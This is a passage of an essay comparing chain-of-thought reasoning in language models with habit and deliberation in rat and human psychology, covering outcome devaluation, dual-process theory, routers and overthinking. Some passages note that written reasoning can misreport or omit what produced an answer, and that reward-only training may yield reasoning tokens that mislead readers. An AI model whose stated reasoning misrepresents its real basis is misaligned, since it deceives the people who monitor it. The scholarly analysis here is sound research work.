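# Chain-of-thought reasoning in language models as deliberative control

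## Habit, deliberation and written reasoning: the terms of the question

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write a lot of it, and much of it reads like a person thinking through a problem, listing options, working out the result of each, and correcting mistakes. This resemblance doesn't show how the text affects the answer. The model may use the text to choose an answer based on a goal and the expected results of each option, which is roughly what people mean by deliberation. Or the answer may still come from response patterns learned in training, with the text playing no part in producing it. Psychologists had a similar question about animals and had to settle it by experiment, because animals can't explain their reasons.

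### Outcome devaluation in rats

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing in order to get the food, or the food may only have strengthened the response, so that the sight of the lever now triggers a press. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Adams and Dickinson that distinguishes these possibilities. The rats received sugar pellets and grain pellets. One kind came only when they pressed the lever, and the other came regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and paired one kind of pellet with stomach illness until the rats refused to eat it. When the lever was returned, with no food available, rats that had pressed for the pellet they now refused pressed less than rats that had received that pellet for free.

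Pressing delivered no pellets in the last stage, so the rats could not have learned by trial and error that the lever now led to a food they disliked. The drop in pressing therefore has to come from combining two things the rat learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings this pellet, and that this pellet is disgusting. The free pellets control for a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box. Either would have reduced pressing in both groups, since both had been ill and both had lost a food they used to eat in that box.

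If the rat keeps pressing for a pellet that it would reject if offered, its behaviour cannot depend on wanting the pellet. The usual interpretation, given by Bouton (2021) in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, is that the animal has linked the response to the situation and the outcome plays no part in producing it. Habitual control is behaviour that a situation triggers because of past training, whatever its outcome is worth now. Goal-directed control is behaviour that depends on the current value of an outcome and on knowledge of what brings it about. Outcome devaluation is the procedure used to distinguish the two. People show the habitual pattern too. *Habits in Dual Process Models* describes a study by Neal and colleagues in which cinema-goers with a popcorn habit said they disliked stale popcorn but ate as much of it as of fresh popcorn.

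With more practice, the same rat can move from one pattern to the other. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises Adams's finding, confirmed by later experiments, that moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation while heavily trained rats carried on. In 1985, Dickinson concluded that a rat's early pressing rests on knowledge of what the lever does, and that long training makes the behaviour independent of the goal. The shift is a matter of degree. Some pressing survived devaluation even in rats that had clearly reacted to it, and Dickinson suspected that this remainder was habit.

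The amount of practice a habit takes to form varies widely. According to Bouton, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit in the ordinary procedure, where the rat presses freely for half an hour or more. His laboratory let rats earn food only during a 30-second tone, and after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses they still pressed less once the food had become repellent. Only about half the tones had brought food. When the experimenters made every tone bring food and kept the number of rewards comparable, habits formed. Bouton's explanation is that attention to an action fades once its reward becomes predictable. This may not cover every case, since predictability made little difference when the cue was the lever sliding into the box. He also found that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings could restore goal-directed pressing, so the rats still knew what the lever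 did after the habit had formed.

Whether behaviour becomes habitual also depends on how reward varies with effort. On a ratio schedule, each press has the same chance of producing food, so the reward rate Y rises in proportion to the press rate B, giving Y = nB, where n is that chance. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed. A common formula is Y = B/(tB + a), where t is the length of the interval and a is a constant of the experiment. As B grows, Y levels off at 1/t, so pressing faster soon adds little. Perez and Dickinson report that ratio-trained rats reacted to devaluation and interval-trained rats did not, even when the two groups had the same probability of reward per press. They suggest that a rat learns what its action does by noticing that more pressing brings more food, which interval training mostly hides. Practice is therefore only one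 of several influences on habit, and the sheer volume of a language model's training does not establish that its behaviour is habitual.

The effect of practice does not carry over easily to people either. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create habits in volunteers by overtraining them. In one attempt, Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the wrists. One group practised each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the students, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal at the signal for that wrist. The group with more practice did not make more of these unnecessary presses. The article also explains why a failed devaluation test is hard to interpret. A person may keep responding because the habit is strong or because goal-directed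 control is weak, and the test alone measures only the balance between the two.

### Desire, belief and working out consequences

Devaluation changes what an animal wants. Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that a purposeful explanation of an action also requires a belief that the action causes the outcome, and that the desire and belief must combine rationally to produce the action. They defended this argument in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Dickinson and Pérez state a criterion for each requirement in *Actions and Habits* (2018). The desire criterion is that behaviour changes when the outcome's value changes. The belief criterion is that this effect depends on the relation between the particular action and its outcome, which the free pellets in the 1981 experiment were included to check.

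Heyes and Dickinson give a good example of behaviour that doesn't rest on a belief about its effects. A pigeon learns that a small light signals food, and it starts to peck at the light. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the bird pecks. The bird gets nothing and after a while stops pecking. Food then follows the light again, so the bird starts to peck again, and the cycle can go on indefinitely. The pigeon is clearly hungry, but if its pecking rested on a belief about what pecking does, it would stop for good.

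In laboratory experiments, too, an animal can meet one criterion and fail another. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* cites a 1998 experiment in which rats with damage to the insular cortex, a region folded deep within the side of the brain, could not adjust to a changed outcome value but still adjusted when the link between action and outcome weakened. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes the reverse in rats given a drug that interferes with memory. They still responded to a change in the food's value but seemed less sensitive to what their pressing achieved. One possible explanation is that when food loses its appeal, rats are also less inclined to approach a place they associate with it, which requires no belief about pressing. Even a clear drop in pressing after devaluation is therefore weaker evidence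 of goal-directed control than it appears, unless the experiment also controls for such associations.

An animal may fail to adjust its behavior even when that behavior is not habitual. Heyes and Dickinson describe a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expects them to want sugar water more, sees no change in their pressing, and concludes that the pressing is habitual. That conclusion would be wrong, because rats do adjust to the switch, but only if they have previously consumed the sugar water and food pellets while thirsty and so had the chance to learn what these are worth in that state.

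Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between model-based and model-free choice. Model-based choice uses a representation of the task (what leads to what, and what each result is worth) to work out the consequences of each option and pick the best. Model-free choice repeats what past reward has favoured, without using such a representation. It eventually adjusts, but only after considerable experience of failing to get the reward (Shea 2008), which is why researchers treat an immediate reaction to devaluation as the mark of goal-directed control. They commonly match model-based choice with goal-directed control and model-free choice with habit, and measure how much people rely on each with laboratory games such as the two-step task.

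Researchers can build the distinction into a machine. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, gave a simulated person two separate components. The habit component matches the current situation against stored cue-and-action pairs. In the other component, a language model proposes actions, predicts what each would lead to and scores the results. Anyone can inspect that agent and see which component supplied an action. In an ordinary language model, a single network produces both recited and worked-out text, so researchers have to infer the kind of control from experiments, as they do with the rat.

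### System 1 and System 2

Discussions of language models more often use the terms "System 1" and "System 2", which are labels from psychology for fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. The psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich gave them a stricter meaning in a 2013 review, *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They preferred to speak of Type 1 and Type 2 processes because the word "system" suggests exactly two pieces of machinery in the head. A Type 1 process runs autonomously when its trigger appears and does not need working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information. A Type 2 process does need working memory, and its defining feature is the ability to hold a supposition apart from what one takes to be true and simulate what would follow from it. Type 1 processes are usually faster and take less effort, but speed and effort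 are not part of the definition. Correctness is not part of it either, because both types of process can produce right or wrong answers.

These categories only partly match the rat researchers'. Habits count as Type 1, but so does recognising a face, which is not a learned action like lever pressing. More importantly, the rat that stops pressing for a spoiled pellet is acting on a goal without language, and probably without anything Evans and Stanovich would call hypothetical thinking. Goal-directed control therefore does not require a written or spoken train of thought. Such a train of thought can also occur without goal-directed control, as when people recite a familiar argument out of habit.

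### How language models came to write out their reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network takes in all the text so far and, in one run called a forward pass, computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, appends it, and runs the network again. In an ordinary transformer, the standard design, every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the next token completes a nursery rhyme or a multiplication. The network's internal settings come from training, first on predicting the next token in an enormous body of writing and then on further tasks such as following instructions. These settings stay fixed while the model answers.

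The input to each pass of the model includes everything it has already written, so a chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer, can affect that answer. It may have no effect, though, because the original question is still in the input and the network may get the answer directly from that.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which made the practice well known, is simple and requires no retraining. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked examples before the question, typically eight for arithmetic. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The usual prompt of the time gave only the answer, 11, while the new one also showed that two cans of three make six and that five and six make eleven. The researchers then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria had after starting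 with 23, using 20 and buying 6 more. With the usual examples, the model answered 27. With the worked examples, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and got 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model and Google's largest PaLM model.

The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they wrote no steps. On problems that needed only one operation, the gain was tiny or negative even for large models.

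Wei and colleagues also tested why the written steps helped. To see whether extra tokens were enough, they had models replace the steps with a row of dots, about as many as there were characters in the equation the problem needed. They also tried putting the reasoning after the answer, in case the worked examples merely called up relevant knowledge. Neither variant did better than ordinary prompting, which is decent evidence that the steps have to come before the answer and have to contain something. But these results are average scores under different prompts, so they don't show whether the steps written for a particular problem produced the answer to that problem. The researchers also read 50 chains that had ended in a correct answer and found all but two sound. This is consistent with the steps having produced the answers, but also with the model writing good explanations for answers it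 could reach anyway.

In these experiments the model imitated reasoning that someone had put in its prompt. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a training method with its model R1 in January 2025. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics or coding problem, and training then raises the probability of the token sequences that ended in a correct answer. In DeepSeek's basic version, the reward depended on the final answer and the layout of the text, not on whether the steps made sense. The reasoning grew longer during training, and the model rechecked its work more often, because such attempts succeeded more often. Many products now offer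 a thinking mode, which switches the written reasoning on or off, or an effort setting, which controls its length.

This procedure makes a response more frequent by rewarding it, which is also how one trains a rat to press a lever. But how a behaviour was learned does not settle what controls it afterwards. The moderately trained rat also learned from reward, yet it stopped pressing when the pellet lost its value. In a reasoning model, reinforcement may have strengthened a general method for working out consequences, a stock of phrases that tend to precede right answers, or a mixture that varies with the problem.

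### Three tests for written reasoning

**Does behaviour follow a changed goal or fact at once?** This test applies outcome devaluation and the Heyes and Dickinson criteria to prompts. An experimenter changes what counts as success, or a fact on which the right choice depends, and looks at the very next answer. A model with fixed weights gets no new training between the change and the answer, so the test resembles the rat's session without food. But a rat learns the pellet's new value by being ill, while a model usually learns of the change by reading about it, which is closer to telling a volunteer that the electrode is off. The model's training may also have contained thousands of similar changes, so that adjusting to them is itself a familiar response. An unusual change is therefore better evidence than a common one. As with the thirsty rats, the experimenter may learn little about the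 model's control from a failure, because the model may have misread the altered wording.

**Does the written reasoning cause the answer?** This question extends the belief criterion, which requires a belief and a desire to produce the behaviour, not merely fit it. Its practical form comes from the controls that Wei and colleagues ran. Causation is easier to test in language models than in rats, because the supposed intermediate step is written down and researchers can delete it, alter it or put it after the answer. A positive result shows that the text influences the answer. Faithful reasoning must also correctly report what produced the answer, and a text can influence an answer while leaving out the consideration that mattered most.

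**Is reasoning used when it is worth the time and computing power?** Type 2 thinking, as Evans and Stanovich define it, uses a scarce resource. In models of how animals arbitrate between habit and planning, the animal weighs the time planning takes against the better choice it may bring. Written reasoning likewise takes time and computing power. If it works like deliberation, a language model should write more of it when a quick answer is likely to be wrong and little when it adds nothing. A user who raises the effort setting has made that judgement for the model, so the interesting case is when the model itself varies the amount of reasoning with the problem.

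*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) takes a slightly different approach to this last question. It defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal. The measure is the model's improvement over random choice, divided by the improvement it would achieve if it made full use of its skills. The researchers estimate the latter by testing each skill alone and simulating the combination. A score of 0 means the model does no better than random choice, and a score of 1 means it makes full use of its skills, even if they are weak. In a task called "cognitive effort", the model is given the heights of several blocks and has to divide them into two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. It can think through many arrangements or simply name one.

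The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities on some tasks, especially when they had to gather information. Most models could estimate a block's height fairly well from repeated noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step towards building a tower. Prompts that urged the models to try hard helped only somewhat. The evidence bears on reasoning models only indirectly, because these models kept inventing the environment's replies and so could not be tested systematically. The definition also differs from the psychologists', since it concerns how fully a system uses its abilities, not whether habit or foresight directs them. The researchers concede that persistence can be misleading here, because a model that keeps measuring a block may simply be stuck in a loop.

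The three tests can give different results. A model might, like the rat, switch to the right answer as soon as the goal changes, without writing anything. It would pass the test of changed goals but provide no written reasoning to test. Another might write steps that determine its answer but copy them from the standard solution to a famous puzzle, and so miss a small change in the puzzle. Its control would still be habitual, even though the text caused the answer. A third might reason soundly and effectively but write two thousand words on a sum it could have answered in one pass.

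## How well System 1 and System 2 describe fast and slow answering in models

Mixed cases like these fit badly into the usual shorthand, which calls a quick answer System 1 and a reasoned answer System 2. The shorthand suggests that a model that writes out its reasoning has gained a second, better way of thinking. Whether that is true depends partly on what the labels mean, and researchers have used them to mean quite different things.

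### What researchers have meant by the labels

The labels entered machine learning before chain-of-thought prompting existed. In his NeurIPS keynote *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Yoshua Bengio (2019) described System 1 as fast, unconscious and "habitual", and classed the deep learning of the time as System 1. He described System 2 as slow, sequential, conscious and linguistic, and presented it as a goal for future deep learning. He wanted networks to recombine familiar concepts in situations that had practically no chance of appearing in their training, as when someone trapped in a car breaks the window with a headrest. He did not mean that they should produce longer output. He expected this to take new designs, such as a bottleneck that lets only a few high-level concepts through at a time. He thought the new abilities would still depend on good System 1 skills,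 including a trained ability to search in the right places.

In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), two researchers at Meta, compared System 1 to attention, which a transformer uses to weigh the earlier text when it computes the next token. Attention gives some weight to irrelevant text. In one of their examples, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and gets 10 more, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Asked for Mary's total, the model LLaMA-2-70B-chat included Max's books in the sum and answered 328. For "System 2", they used the same network, with the same attention, twice. It first rewrote the problem with only the relevant parts, then answered from the rewritten version. This removed the sentence about Max, and the model correctly answered 25. On trivia questions that included a user's opinion about the answer,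 the procedure raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% accuracy on the same questions without the opinion.

*From System 1 to System 2*, a survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), sorts whole models instead. It says that ordinary language models such as GPT-4o resemble System 1 and that reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 emulate System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's handbook by Roitman (2026), counts every model that writes token by token as System 2, whether or not it reasons first. It keeps "System 1" for models that return a category or a probability in one or a few forward passes, typically within 10 to 70 milliseconds. An ordinary chatbot that answers at once is therefore System 1 for Li and colleagues but System 2 for Roitman. *Program Distillation* (2026) uses four systems. It also classes chain of thought as System 2, but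 its System 1 covers intuitive processes tied to a model of the world, and it counts an ordinary computer program written by a language model as System 0 because running the program requires no model.

Readers therefore learn very little from the statement that a model "uses System 2" unless they know whose definition of System 2 is meant. Daniel Kahneman, whose book made the names famous, was more careful than many who borrowed them. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that he called the two systems "fictitious characters".

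### Speed, effort, working memory and mechanism

Speed is the easiest feature to match. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) describes a model trained on a stronger model's answers, 40% of which included written-out reasoning. Its replies averaged 9,155 tokens in thinking mode and 847 when prompted not to think, and longer replies take longer to produce. But a slow response isn't necessarily deliberate, since reciting a long poem is also slow. Evans and Stanovich left speed out of their definition for that kind of reason.

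The comparison is weaker for effort. Type 2 thinking in people draws on a limited resource, and rehearsing a string of digits interferes with it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), which models human thinking as pattern completion, treats the rehearsal as a process that keeps competing with the main one. A language model answering a question has no second task to carry out, and it runs every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question. "Effort" in a product's effort setting therefore means the amount of text the model generates. Generating more text uses electricity and costs the product's owner money, but it does not tire the model.

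Working memory matters most here because Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processes by it. Models match this feature fairly well, since a model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in every later pass, much as a person keeps a subtotal in mind. But a person holds only a few items for a few seconds, while the model keeps thousands of tokens word for word. As the candy problem shows, irrelevant text therefore stays in the input and can keep affecting the answer. Evans and Stanovich also require the thinker to keep suppositions separate from beliefs. A model can mark a supposition for the reader by writing "suppose the number is even", but the words alone don't show that the network keeps it separate from the facts of the problem.

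An ordinary language model uses the same mechanism for fast and slow answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) observes that a model generates its reasoning tokens and its answer tokens in the same way. *ThinkJev* (2026) gets both a fast and a slow answer to a multiple-choice decision from one network. It reads the probability that the model gives each option straight away, then has the model write out a thought and reads the probabilities of the same options again.

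This would count heavily against the comparison if people had two separate mechanisms, but psychologists disagree about whether they do. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber first presented their theory of reasoning as a dual-process theory. By 2017, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, they had rejected the idea of two kinds of mechanism and placed perception and deliberate reasoning at the ends of one continuum. *A Theory of Appropriateness* similarly models intuition as a short chain of thought and deliberation as a long one. So a model with a single mechanism could still deliberate, but nobody can infer from the label that reasoning training has added a separate deliberating part.

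Li and colleagues also describe System 2 as more accurate and rational than System 1, a view that Evans and Stanovich list among the fallacies about their theory. Mercier and Sperber go further and argue that reasoning has its own biases, which show up most when people reason alone. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025) provides some evidence that the two systems suit different tasks in models too. Models trained towards System 2 did better on arithmetic and symbolic problems, and models trained towards System 1 did better on common sense.

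The boundary between fast and slow answering also moves as models grow. *ThinkSum* (2022) compares this growth to human practice, which turns laboured reasoning into intuition, since a large model can immediately answer some problems that a small one cannot. A problem that requires written steps in one model may need none in its successor, so "System 2" better describes how a particular model handles a particular problem than the model itself.

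### The argument that a chain of habits is still a habit

A sceptic can set psychology's two systems aside and still argue that nothing in a reasoning model deliberates. The argument goes like this:

1. Every token of the reasoning is a learned response to the text before it.
2. A chain of learned responses is still a habit.
3. Behaviour that is merely habit is not deliberation.

If all three are true, the length of the chain makes no difference. A thousand habitual steps are as habitual as one.

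The definitions used so far imply that habit is not deliberation, provided that the claim applies to the behaviour as a whole. Some philosophers would demand more. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe Paul Boghossian's condition that a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion. If only a subject with beliefs can do that, and language models have none, then they don't reason, and no experiment on their written steps will change this. But that standard would also make it hard to credit the rat that stops pressing for a spoiled pellet with reasoning, and it is stricter than requiring that a goal and expected results guide behaviour.

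The claim that every reasoning token is a learned response is true in one sense, since all the network's parameters come from training. But the sceptic needs "learned response" to mean something narrower, such as a phrase that follows another because the two often occurred together. Millière and Buckner call a related inference the "redescription fallacy". Some people conclude that, because language models are trained to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all they do. This ignores later training for other purposes and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system does.

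Training can produce at least two kinds of response. A model may continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" because of those particular words, or it may learn a procedure that works whatever the words are, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". Millière and Buckner take this distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, and describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a transformer learned a procedure of the second kind. The transformer read small programs in which one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third, and had to report the final value. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts, but later it followed the chain of assignments correctly whichever variables were involved. The researchers confirmed that it used this procedure by interfering with its internal activity.

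The distinction is less clear in language models trained on ordinary text than in that network, which was trained on one formal task. Kim and colleagues, also cited by Millière and Buckner, found a general circuit for syllogisms that other parts of the network could override when the logical conclusion clashed with common knowledge. A single reasoning token may therefore come from a stock phrase, from a general rule, or from a stock phrase that has overridden a general rule.

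The sceptic's weakest premise is that a chain of learned responses must be a habit. A pupil who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper follows drilled steps, such as recalling that six sevens are 42, writing the 2 and carrying the 4. Yet the pupil has probably never produced the answer, 29,842, before, and would get a different one if a single digit of the problem changed. If the teacher asks only for the last digit, the pupil can stop after the first step. The calculation as a whole therefore responds to the problem and the goal, even though each step is routine. Reciting the Lord's Prayer is also a chain of learned responses, but the sceptic is right to call that a habit, because each line just prompts the next.

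Results in mathematics show that models sometimes do more than recite in their chains of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one attempt. The model could not have memorised a solution because none existed, though every step it used may have been familiar. A chain of learned steps can therefore lead to an answer that was not itself learned. The result does not show how the model selected the steps, or in particular whether it compared what different steps would lead to.

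### Inner speech and thinking out loud

Human thinking may be built in a similar way. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* starts from an old dispute about small children who talk to themselves. Jean Piaget saw this talk as a sign of immaturity that later disappears. Lev Vygotsky thought that it helps the child solve problems and eventually turns into silent inner speech. Buckner gives the example of tying shoelaces, for which many cultures have a rhyme about rabbit ears or animals going under logs. The child knows the rhyme by heart, but saying it keeps the actions in order and directs attention to the right part of the lace. Adults seem to use inner speech too. When experimenters made them repeat irrelevant sentences, they got worse at orienting themselves in tasks that required combining the geometry of a space with other cues.

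Buckner connects this with Paul Smolensky's 1988 proposal. Neural networks of the time were good at completing patterns but poor at following explicit rules. Smolensky suggested a network could run a slow, serial "rule interpreter" on top of its pattern completion, whose program would be written in sentences. Buckner argues that a language model used as inner speech would acquire many features of System 2 just from the way it works. It produces one token at a time, in an abstract vocabulary with grammatical structure, and can use its own output as memory.

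The reply to the sceptic is that if a series of learned steps could never amount to deliberation, people who talk themselves through a problem would not be deliberating either. This refutes the sceptic's premise about chains, but it gives no positive evidence that today's reasoning models deliberate, and Buckner himself claims less than that. He thinks that a language model without added parts is a poor candidate for an agent because it lacks stable goals and lasting memories. He calls it an "agent smoothie", blended from the writing of millions of people. He is more hopeful about systems in which the language model is one component.

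In one such system, Tree of Thoughts, a program has GPT-4 propose several next steps, scores them, and searches among them for a route to the goal. In a game where the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, the system solved 74% of the puzzles, while GPT-4 alone solved 7.3%. The part of this system that compares options is easy to identify. In a reasoning model, one network both proposes and criticises steps in a single stream of text, so it is harder to tell whether the model is really comparing options or only producing text that looks like a comparison.

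Inner speech may also matter less to human reasoning than the analogy assumes. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) cites evidence from people with aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, that logical reasoning does not depend on natural language. If so, inner speech can support human reasoning without being the reasoning itself, and the same could be true of a model's chain of thought.

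Chalmers (2025) makes a modest version of the comparison in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, writing that reasoning models do something "at least analogous" to human thinking out loud, in that the stated steps feed back into the reasoning. But the text often misreports what happens inside the model and probably leaves a great deal out, so he does not conclude that it is a reliable record.

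Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam object more strongly to calling the tokens thinking. As Millière and Buckner summarise their case, each line of a proof that a person writes out is a key part of the input to the next. This need not be so in a reasoning model, because the logical validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and training on nonsensical steps can even improve performance. *State over Tokens* gives a plausible reason why this could happen. If training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning tokens can take any form that helps to produce it, including one that misleads a reader of English.

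Chalmers and Kambhampati's group disagree less than they seem to. Tokens can feed back into the computation, as Chalmers says, by some route other than their ordinary meaning. The pupil's carried 4 contributes to the answer because it stands for four tens. If a 4 in a model's chain worked only as a cue that happened to precede right answers, deleting it might change the answer, but the model would not be doing the multiplication written there. Still, evidence that invalid steps can accompany right answers on some tasks does not establish that valid steps contribute nothing on others, so each kind of task needs its own test.

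### Choosing between habit and planning

A deliberating agent also needs a way to decide when to deliberate. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an influential answer for the brain in 2005. They assumed that the brain has a planner, which makes model-based choices, and a habit controller, which makes model-free choices by looking up a stored value for each action. Each controller estimates how uncertain its values are, and the controller with less uncertainty determines what the animal does.

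The two controllers' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. The planner can learn from little experience, but each step it simulates introduces small errors that practice does not remove. The habit controller needs much more experience, but can then act without further calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after n rewarded lever presses the expected squared error is 100/n for the habit controller and 20/n + 2 for the planner, where the 2 comes from the simulation.

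| Rewarded presses | Habit controller's uncertainty | Planner's uncertainty | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | Planner |
| 40 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie |
| 100 | 1 | 2.2 | Habit |

Control passes to habit after 40 presses. In a simpler task with a simulation error of 1, the planner would keep control until the 80th press.

If the food becomes repellent after press 100, the planner immediately lowers its value for pressing. The habit controller keeps its outdated value and its low uncertainty, so the rat keeps pressing. This reproduces the difference that Adams found between moderately and heavily trained rats. It also shows a weakness of the rule, which works only as well as the controllers' estimates of their own uncertainty.

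### Effort settings, routers and self-chosen length

The user or developer chooses an effort setting in advance, usually without knowing how hard the next question will be, so the setting does not arbitrate in this sense.

Routers come closer to the System 1 and System 2 description. *SOMA* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a fast model handles an input and software passes it to a slower or stronger model if the result is uncertain. In *Synergy-of-Thoughts* (2024), a large model overrides a smaller one whenever the smaller one's proposed step has low confidence. ThinkJev allows the same with a single model, since a program can accept the immediate probabilities or have the model generate a thought first.

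These systems use the uncertainty of the fast answer, whereas Daw, Niv and Dayan's rule compares it with the uncertainty of the slow one. The difference matters when reasoning would not help. If a model never saw the date of an obscure treaty in training, it will be uncertain about the date and a router will call for reasoning, but reasoning can't supply the date. Routers can also fail in the same way as the overtrained rat. If someone changes one word in a famous puzzle, the fast model may give the original answer with great confidence, and the router will not call for reasoning.

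Some developers try to train models to choose between fast and slow processing. *System-1.5 Reasoning* (2025) adds a small trained component that lets unimportant steps leave the network after a few layers and sends important ones through more of them. The resulting model performed about as well as one with ordinary chain-of-thought training and ran more than 20 times as fast. The model in *NaturalThoughts* could also choose whether to reason, and its replies then averaged 1,642 tokens, between the averages for the two fixed modes. That is weak evidence that the model chose well, because the researchers had mixed reasoned and direct answers at random in the training examples, without regard to which questions needed reasoning.

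In the same experiment, a model that had learned only from reasoned answers still wrote 5,134 tokens on average after being told not to think, which looks much like habit. The question seems to have triggered the reasoning despite the instruction. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found a wider pattern of this kind, in which reasoning models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning much less well than instructions about their answers.

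Starting to reason can therefore be a habit even if the reasoning itself is deliberate. For example, many people make a shopping list out of habit and then think carefully about what to put on it.

### Reasoning length and human response times

If a model adjusts its reasoning to the problem, its chains should be longest on problems that people also find hard. De Varda and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote with the time people took on seven kinds of reasoning task. Arthur reports that token counts and human times rose together, both across the kinds of task and among problems of the same kind, and that five other models gave similar results.

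Some of this could have a simpler explanation. Syllogisms with "some A are not B" tend to be harder than those with "all A are B", and a model could have learned to write more when it sees the harder form, without searching any more thoroughly. Arthur therefore chose abductive reasoning, in which one picks the best explanation for some facts and the form of the problem reveals little about its difficulty. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance (the correct answer). Arthur gave 160 such items to seven reasoning models, one ordinary model and 120 people, who each answered 40.

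People naturally take longer over longer items, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing human response times with the models' token counts. Among the seven reasoning models, the remaining correlation ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. Human times are noisy, which limits how much of their variation any model could explain, and the best model accounted for about 35% of that explainable variation. Models and people also tended to fail on the same items. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, on items it got wrong.

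The effect is real, but its connection with reasoning training is uncertain. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, a difference that could be due to chance. Arthur also mentions published criticisms of the earlier study. Dujmović, and Vankov and colleagues, doubt that the correlation shows that models and brains use corresponding procedures, and Hu questions whether the length of a chain measures effort at all.

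Hu's doubt seems to me the more serious for this question. A network might detect in its first pass that two explanations are almost equally good, write a long discussion for that reason, and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Its reasoning would be longest on the hard items, as Arthur found, without having affected the answers.

### Overthinking

Whether the extra text earns its cost is something researchers can measure directly. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, divide the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which reasoning multiplies the number of tokens:

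score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1, which the researchers treat as breaking even. That threshold is a convention, since the value of five points depends on the application. They applied the measure to seven sets of test questions, using models available in spring 2026.

Difficulty was a poor guide to whether reasoning helped. The average score was above 1 for competition mathematics, programming and following detailed instructions. It was low for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two sets of hard questions classified as depending largely on recalling knowledge. In mathematics, each step produces something the next one needs, but further reasoning does not supply a fact the model lacks. A model that reasons longer whenever a question is hard will therefore waste much of its effort.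 A close match with human response times would not reveal this waste, because people also spend a long time trying to remember things they never knew.

Models waste reasoning on easy questions when a quick answer would already have been right. Wani and colleagues cite earlier work on basic mathematics in which much longer reasoning did not steadily improve accuracy. They also cite evidence that smaller reasoning models write disproportionately long chains, apparently to make up for their lower ability.

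Wani and colleagues found that higher effort settings brought diminishing returns in every model family they examined. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, moving GPT-5.2 from medium effort to its highest setting added 2.3 points of accuracy, while the score fell from 8.0 to 3.8. Accuracy fell in two cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond at maximum effort, and GPT-5.2 lost half a point on a programming test. Wani and colleagues suggest that a model that has already reached the right answer may switch to a wrong one if it keeps reasoning. That could well happen, but these figures are weak evidence for it because GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a loss of 1.7 points is about three questions.

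## What computation written steps make possible

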